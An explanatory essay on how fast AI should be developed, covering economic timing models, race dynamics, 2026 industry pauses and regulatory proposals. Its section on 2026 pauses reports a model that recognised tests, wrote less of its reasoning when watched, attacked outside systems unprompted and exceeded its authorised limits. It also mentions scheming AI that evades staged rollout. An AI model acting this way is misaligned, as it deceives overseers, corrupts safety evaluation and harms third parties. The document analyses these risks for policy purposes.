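Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that would permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential, even if nobody dies. If settling the stars depends on results that no human mind can grasp, a permanent comprehension requirement would be an existential catastrophe. A requirement that only delayed settlement by a thousand years would do almost no harm by comparison.

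The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people should put more weight on speed, because those people have to live long enough to benefit. The 2026 paper analyzes that case and leaves future generations for later work.

### What faster growth is worth

Faster growth brings wealth as well as longer lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept for it. In his simpler model, AI makes consumption grow at rate *g* but carries a yearly risk *δ* of extinction. People should keep using it as long as

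*v*(*c*) < *g*/*δ*

Here *c* is consumption per person and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v*(*c*) at 6 for the United States, since Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and each consume about $40,000 a year.

Suppose growth is 10 per cent a year. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is already less than 6, so people should never start. If the risk is 1 per cent, *g*/*δ* is 10, and they should continue until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

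How long people should use the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called *γ*. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, there is a limit to how much wellbeing consumption can bring, and they should stop after four and a half years, by which time they would be 57 per cent richer and have accepted a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

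With the same numbers, the country with unrestricted machines has about 105 times the output after 20 years of the one that holds growth at 3 per cent. If everyone shares the output, people in the unrestricted country have about 71 per cent more wellbeing in that year when *γ* is 1, but only about 9 per cent more when *γ* is 2. A rate restriction can therefore reduce output enormously while reducing wellbeing fairly little, at least in a country as rich as the United States is now. The loss of wellbeing would be much greater for poor people, and Jones points out that they should be more willing to gamble on growth.

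His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt the AI. It also lets AI reduce deaths from other causes. The table shows the highest risk that people should accept, assuming the AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year.

| How fast consumption loses value | AI leaves the death rate at 1% | AI halves the death rate to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
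| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Infinite growth changes the cautious cases little. When *γ* is 2, the acceptable risk without longer lives rises only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent, because even infinite consumption can't raise wellbeing above its ceiling. Halving the death rate matters far more. Someone who has enough money may care little about having more, but an extra hundred years of life is worth some risk to the years they already have. The case for hurrying therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth, at least for people in rich countries.

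If AI brings only wealth, people who discount the future less should accept less risk, because they have more to lose. But if AI also halves the death rate, they should accept far more risk, because longer lives benefit every later generation. With *γ* at 2, infinite growth and very little discounting, the highest acceptable risk is 3.1 per cent without longer lives and 91 per cent with them.

This need not contradict *Astronomical Waste*, because Jones considers a different choice. In his model, people either adopt the AI or go without it forever, whereas in Bostrom's paper they can adopt it later. Jones acknowledges that delaying until the risk is lower may be better. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds pauses to the model. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden finds that pausing is best in some cases.

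### Learning about harms on the way

The models so far involve one big decision, when to launch. But many harms come from using a technology widely before anyone knows what it does. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a technology that can spread through an economy one sector at a time while society learns about its risks. In this model, adoption should be gradual, slow at first and faster later.

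In a made-up example, an AI system would bring each of 100 industries a benefit of 1 a year for 20 years. There is a 20 per cent chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would appear in the first year and give every industry using it a loss of 30 and no benefit. If all the industries adopt it at once, they gain 2,000 if it is sound and lose 3,000 if it isn't, an average gain of 1,000. If five try it for a year and the rest follow only if nothing goes wrong, they gain 1,905 or lose 150, and the average gain rises to 1,494. By waiting, they give up about 5 per cent of the benefit if the system is sound and avoid nearly all of the loss if it isn't.

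Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) also find that, if the damage from a new technology is large and proportional to how productive the technology is, a faster-growing technology calls for slower adoption. People usually say the opposite about AI, that its promise is a reason to hurry. In the online appendix, they show that the faster the old technology improves, the less potential damage from the new one is needed to justify staying with the old one.

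Companies left to themselves will tend to adopt AI too quickly, because other people bear some of the damage. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors could give the best results.

Gradual adoption helps when a harm appears early, on a small scale, and while people can still undo it. The harm from a biased lending program might well fit this description, but a schemer of the kind Cotra describes would cause no trouble in the five industries that tried it. Waiting for harms to appear also fails when the first one could be extinction. In those cases, the time gained by moving slowly has to go into research that finds the flaw before anyone relies on the system.

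### Values and facts

Some of the disagreement over speed is about whose interests count. Suppose everyone agrees that launching AGI now carries a 20 per cent risk, and that this risk will fall by a tenth each year. The waiting times below come from applying the break-even rule continuously, and the 0.1 per cent danger is a made-up figure.

| What people want to protect | Best delay | Risk at launch |
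|---|---|---|
| People now alive, with Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year | 8 months | 18.6% |
| People now alive, with today's death rate of 0.75% a year | 11 years | 6% |
| Humanity's whole future, with a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes | 29 years | 0.9% |
| A billion-year future, with no other dangers | 160 years | about 1 in 100 million |

The first two lines differ in what they assume about death rates, and the others mainly in the values they assume. Even counting a billion-year future doesn't justify waiting ten million years, because if the risk keeps falling at this rate, it becomes negligible long before then. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent however long people waited, none of these views would give people who meant to launch eventually a reason to delay. So people who disagree completely about future generations should still care whether waiting would make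 the machines safer.

Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so a society that gives priority to the worst-off should hurry more. Someone who thinks a life is complete at about seventy should want to wait longer, because the young might lose their chance of a full life while the old would gain little from more years. Bostrom rejects this view, citing a study of hospital patients over eighty in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

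People also want things that a count of healthy years leaves out. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader mentions wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end and "wanting to live in a world which they understand". For someone who feels strongly about understanding their world, a comprehension requirement has value even if it makes nobody safer.

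In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, a critic of Bostrom's paper, calls acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His concern is not just for distant generations, since he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He is one of the existing people whose lives Bostrom is trying to lengthen, so their disagreement must be at least partly about how dangerous AI is and how much safer a delay would make it.

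### Whether people would use the time to reduce risk

A year's delay lowers the risk only if someone uses the year to make the machines safer. Gan (2026) models this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* with an AI laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. The risk in the model is that people irreversibly lose control of AI. If the laboratory pauses its research and gives all its computing power to customers, it learns nothing about safety and faces the same risk when it resumes.

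Gan's main example follows AI progress from a system that can fully automate software engineering to one that beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of thinking. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, both figures taken from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk below a fixed level and to delay the finish by no more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up.

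The final machine would be about 57 times too dangerous. If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety, it could halve the danger about every three months and make the machine safe enough in about 17 months. It has 30 months in all, but it must also build the machine in that time. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, the laboratory could not keep both promises under any plan.

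One workable plan is to do the safety research first and then develop the machine along its original path. In the model, available computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that starts a year late can carry out its planned capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. At the lowest productivity for which this plan keeps both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent and customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

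A cut from 75 to 8 per cent would be well worth the delay under any of the values in the table. But Gan says that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, and the starting figures are one group's judgements. His results show how productive the research would have to be for a delay to be very worthwhile, but not that it would be that productive.

Unlike an ordinary pause, a comprehension requirement guarantees that people spend the delay trying to understand something. Whether this makes machines safer depends on what people study. Research into how an AI reaches its decisions might reveal that it is deceiving people, while learning why its new drug cures arthritis makes the drug safer but provides little evidence about whether the AI will accept correction. If a requirement covered every discovery, specialists could spend most of their time on proofs and molecules,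 leaving too few people for the more urgent research.

### How delay can raise risk

Waiting can also be dangerous. Gan separates the danger of taking a step to a more capable machine from the danger of having the present machines in use. Going slowly makes the step safer only if people learn something on the way, and it prolongs the danger from the present machines. If those machines carry a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe each month, taking 24 months over a step instead of 12 adds nearly 6 percentage points of risk. People would need to make the step at least that much safer to keep the total risk from rising.

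Bostrom adds that the years just before AGI may be unusually dangerous, because weaker AI could help people make biological weapons or push rival states towards war. A safe superintelligence might protect people against such threats, so postponing it would leave them exposed for longer. This argument holds only if the superintelligence is likely to be safe.

A pause can also lead to a sudden jump in progress. If a government stops companies from training new models but computer chips and methods keep improving, they will be able to advance much faster when the pause ends. In Gan's example, the available computing power quadruples in a year. A laboratory that had half of the available computing power both before and after the pause would resume with four times the research power it had when it stopped. To make the pause a simple delay, the government would have to keep limiting the laboratory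 afterwards.

If people pause AI development too early and nothing bad happens, they may decide that the warnings were false and ignore later ones, when a pause would do more good. Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent, because the people in charge might find a reason to extend it each time the agreed end date arrived. A strict worldwide ban would make a permanent pause more likely and might need surveillance that was itself dangerous.

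Bostrom does not estimate how likely most of these possible dangers are. Several depend on how people arrange the pause. A company six months ahead of its rivals can use four of those months for safety tests without any new law, and its pause ends by itself when the others catch up. A national ban lasts longer, but research may move to military projects that the ban exempts, or to countries that take fewer precautions.

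## Whether developers and states can hold to a slower pace

A company that slows down alone can fall behind its rivals, just as a country can. A rival can win over its customers, investors and researchers while it works on safety. Companies may therefore be unwilling to slow down first, even if every one of them would prefer that they all did.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

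A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it. To the other teams it is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, losing to a team that builds a safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *e* is 1 and both teams know that team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. If A sets its safety at 0.5, it scores 1.0. B can beat that by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, which gives it nearly a 20 per cent chance of success. B prefers that to losing, which is worth nothing to it. To prevent this, A has to cut its safety to 0.3. B could then match A's score only by dropping every precaution, which would make a disaster certain. So A wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

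When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* were 0.5 in this example, A's safety level would be 0.6. The more capable team wins in either case, as it would if both took full precautions, but the race makes its AI much more dangerous.

Teams take more care when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. Suppose both teams take full precautions and *µ* is 2. If one team cuts its safety to 0.99, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 50.5 per cent, but winning would carry a 1 per cent risk of disaster. The two effects cancel out, so the team has no reason to make the cut. The table gives the chance of disaster under the model's formulas.

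| Conditions | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows its rival is close takes risks to stay ahead. In this model, ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge. But once teams know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' capabilities can reduce the danger if enmity is low and cutting corners brings a large gain, as in the third row.

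This creates a difficulty for any agreement to slow down. Members need to confirm that the others are complying, but if the agreement collapses, hostile rivals who have learned how close they are will race more recklessly. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy about progress can prevent the trust an agreement needs. Inspectors would avoid much of the problem by checking each team's precautions while keeping its capabilities confidential.

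### If nobody were competing

Even if no one had to race to protect what they own, some countries would still want to develop AI quickly. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano calls competitive pressure "in some sense" the only reason there is a problem. If everyone's property were completely secure, cautious people could develop AI slowly on their own land. But most resources in the universe are unclaimed, and a country ten years ahead in technology would expect to reach space first and claim more of them.

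But he adds that most people want nicer things next year, so many would use AI as soon as it was practical even if they had no rivals. He guesses that without competition the problem would "maybe" be a third as large.

Christiano offered the figure in conversation and gave no way to measure it. If it is roughly right, a government would still face voters who want their cures now, even if a treaty ended all competition. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. That seems to conflict with the demand for faster cures, but someone can hold that view and still want a new drug for her own illness immediately.

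Christiano also thinks that people's behaviour will affect the outcome more than technical research done in advance. But he thinks research is easier to influence, because increasing it by 10 per cent is cheap, while changing people's behaviour by as much would be "a kind of epic project".

### Pauses in 2026

The two leading AI companies had both written rules that let them keep up with a less careful rival. Rodriguez points out that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Both rules resemble the race model, in which the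 leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows.

Even so, both companies slowed down that year. In August, OpenAI held up its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests, because its new model, Astra, had proved extremely good at hacking. As Rodriguez recounts, the testers found that Astra could recognise a test about half the time. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

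OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September so that it could work on safety and security, after its agents had attacked outside systems without being asked to. The company said this had a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). It also dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026).

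These decisions are evidence that companies can be cautious despite competition. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a finished product while Anthropic was close behind or ahead. But OpenAI acted after its own systems had alarmed it, and a company that had seen no trouble from its systems would have had less reason to stop.

### "An extra year or two"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. He linked the phrase "pace the frontier" to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by AI employees. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that he expected more capable agents to do far more damage than OpenAI's had done. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if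 researchers used the time well.

He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with it. The models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them to make later models safe would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But current models show many of the faults researchers want to understand. This fits Bostrom's view that waiting is most valuable when there is an advanced system to study.

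Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would admit outside evaluators and give them much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help, since some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek whatever agreement with authoritarian ones they could verify. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's main worry, because a company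 can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay was at least six weeks and that no particular incident prompted it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to projects such as alignment. Moving them may matter more than the delay, since six weeks is about a ninth of an extra year and the delay slows only one company.

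In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he expects other companies to follow. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. The race model leaves out this effect because it assumes that precautions only slow a team down. The effect is probably strongest for visible practices that take little effort, such as publishing a risk report. A company that stops training for a year would have to attract a great many recruits to make up for the loss. Amodei also admits that Anthropic influences others most when it leads, but that staying in the lead speeds up the race.

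### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejected the slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that his reason was "whoever wins AI wins". If that is true, a government that slows down may lose and never get another chance.

*Keep the Future Human* challenges the idea that anyone wins an AGI race. In its chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre lists four ways a race can end. The racers stop, by agreement or by force, one of them wins and stops the rest, they destroy each other's ability to continue, or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. A country that builds AGI first has not won until it stops its rivals from building their own. Those rivals can see this coming and may attack its laboratories or chip factories first, and some have nuclear weapons. If several reach superintelligence together,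 Aguirre expects either war or machines that nobody controls. Trump's view is more persuasive if the winner can control what it builds and disarm its rivals without a war, but nobody has shown that either is possible.

A related argument is that restraint hands the lead to whoever is least careful, so caution by one company can increase the overall risk of disaster. In an invented example, a careful company has a 70 per cent chance of finishing first and would run a 20 per cent risk of disaster, while its rival would run a 40 per cent risk. The overall risk is 26 per cent. If the careful company slows down, it may cut its own risk to 15 per cent, but if its chance of finishing first drops to 40 per cent, the overall risk rises to 30 per cent.

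With the same numbers, if both companies slow down equally and cut their risks by a quarter, the overall risk falls to 19.5 per cent. The argument is therefore a reason to seek an agreement as well as a reason not to slow down alone. The argument also depends on knowing which company is the careful one. Aguirre remarks that every company and country in the race believes it will be the best steward of the power it seeks.

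In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement among the leading developers to slow down could protect their lead, whatever their motives.

China's reaction was similar. Alberto quotes a description of the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and says the state-run newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. There were some grounds for this suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants any slowdown to keep China from overtaking, with restrictions on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. In the race model, such restrictions raise the leader's safety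 by widening its lead but lower it by increasing enmity. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. If export controls widen the lead to 0.4 but raise enmity to 1, its safety falls to 0.4. The controls improve safety only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to hold back a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). OpenAI's shelved release supports him by showing that companies sometimes delay a product they consider unsafe. But each company decides for itself what is unsafe, and Astra's release shows that a company may go ahead when its testers can't tell whether a product is safe.

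In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more basic objection, that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies, whose main harms were problems like inequality. A licence that only three companies could afford, for instance, would give those three even more power. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather reduce uncertainty about AI and make society better able to withstand shocks, which would be useful whether or not they are right about superintelligence.

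### What governments agreed to

In late September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but sets no limit on how fast the companies may advance. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei welcomed it because it recommends steps similar to his own.

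The United States and China agreed the same month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold what Axios called a "super intelligence" dialogue (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel doesn't slow either side down, but if a runaway American system attacked Chinese computers, it could prevent a war by letting the United States quickly tell China that nobody had ordered the attack. Regular talks might also reduce enmity, which in the model makes the race safer even if neither side slows down.

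Both governments have formally agreed to talk, but not to slow down. Some American legislators want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

### Limits on how far machines can outpace people

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposes something close to Wiener's condition. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were too far beyond human understanding. The limit would rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

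This would be much less burdensome than a comprehension requirement. OpenAI would limit the machine rather than each of its results, so nobody would have to study every proof or molecule before using it. The limit would also give less protection, because people could still come to depend on thousands of results they had never understood.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so better models have lower scores. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code, and that the measure misses improvements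 from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much more capable. OpenAI also doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Amodei would rely on law. Diario TI reports that he wants public agencies or licensed outsiders to test models and to have the power to block their training or release. He would also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

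Suppose a company takes six months to build each model with the help of the last one. If it did nothing during each 90-day wait, each model would take nine months, and progress would slow by a third. If AI cut the building time to one month, the same wait would raise the total to four months, and progress would slow by three-quarters. The wait therefore limits the rate of progress, and slows it most when AI speeds up research the most. The company could reduce the loss by continuing to work with its older model during the wait.

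### Tools without AGI

Aguirre wants to keep most of AI's benefits and avoid the race altogether. Under his proposal, governments would allow powerful tools but "close the gates" to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The gates would open only if humanity as a whole decided to open them, after it had learned how to do so safely.

Aguirre's plan has four parts. Companies would measure and report the computing power they use to train and run AI. Governments would cap the computing power used for training, to limit how capable a system becomes, and for running it, to limit how fast it works. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm those systems caused, even if the developers had been careful, while makers of more limited tools would get legal protection. Regulators would demand stronger proof of safety for more dangerous systems.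 He thinks countries could begin with reporting and liability and work towards international agreements like those on nuclear weapons.

Many benefits would remain under Aguirre's plan. A program that predicts how a drug binds to a protein needs no autonomy. A system that writes proofs for Lean to check could be general within mathematics but have no access to anything else. Rodriguez adds that people could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and still use the present ones, which she thinks could transform science and medicine. The main loss would be machines whose benefit comes from their autonomy, such as one that runs a laboratory for months without supervision. Nobody knows whether curing most diseases requires machines like that, but if it does, the plan would lead to many deaths that they could have prevented.

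The boundary would also be hard to police. A company can build a capable, general model that waits for instructions, and a customer can then write software that lets it act on its own. Such software can make a great difference, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. Customers would always have a reason to add autonomy, because every hour a machine works unsupervised saves an hour of wages. A regulator would therefore have to monitor how people use a model as well as test it before release.

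Computing power is easier to measure than autonomy. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, and Aguirre proposes building in security features, like those in modern phones, that could stop a chip from exceeding its limit. But chips without these features are already in use. More efficient methods would also weaken a fixed cap. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a cap set at a tenth of what AGI needs now would permit AGI in a little over three years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, against growing opposition from chip owners.

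### Checking and enforcement

The proposals differ greatly in what inspectors would have to see and what would happen to a company that cheated.

| Limit | What inspectors would have to check | What would make a company comply |
|---|---|---|
| A pause by one company | That training has stopped | Its own promise and public pressure |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Every model's score on a shared test | OpenAI names no penalty |
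| Amodei's waiting period | Which models the company uses for research | An agency that can block training |
| Aguirre's computing caps | Where advanced chips are and how much work they do | Chip makers and locks inside the chips |
| A comprehension requirement | Whether specialists understand each result before anyone builds on it | An agency with access to unpublished research |

Outside evaluators could help with most of these. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that risk reports will restrain a company that wants to evade the rules, since it can satisfy the letter of the law with a document it doesn't take seriously.

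Inspectors can miss some violations, but they have to catch serious ones quickly. If a company gains a month's lead for every month it cheats, catching it within two months limits its lead to two months. Its rivals can probably tolerate that and keep to the agreement. If catching it takes two years, each rival has a strong reason to cheat first.

The size of the equipment helps countries check whether others are keeping to a slower pace. A data centre large enough to train a leading model uses as much electricity as a sizeable city, so a government would struggle to hide one. It could more easily lie about what the computers were doing, which is why Aguirre wants the chips themselves to record how much computation they perform.

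A comprehension requirement would be the hardest to check, because an inspector can see that a data centre is running but not whether anyone understood last week's result before using it this week. She could pick ten results at random and ask the company's specialists to explain them. If the company ignored the rule for half of its results, the sample would almost certainly include one that nobody could explain. If it broke the rule for only one result in a thousand, she would miss it about 99 per cent of the time, even though that result might be the method behind the company's next AI.
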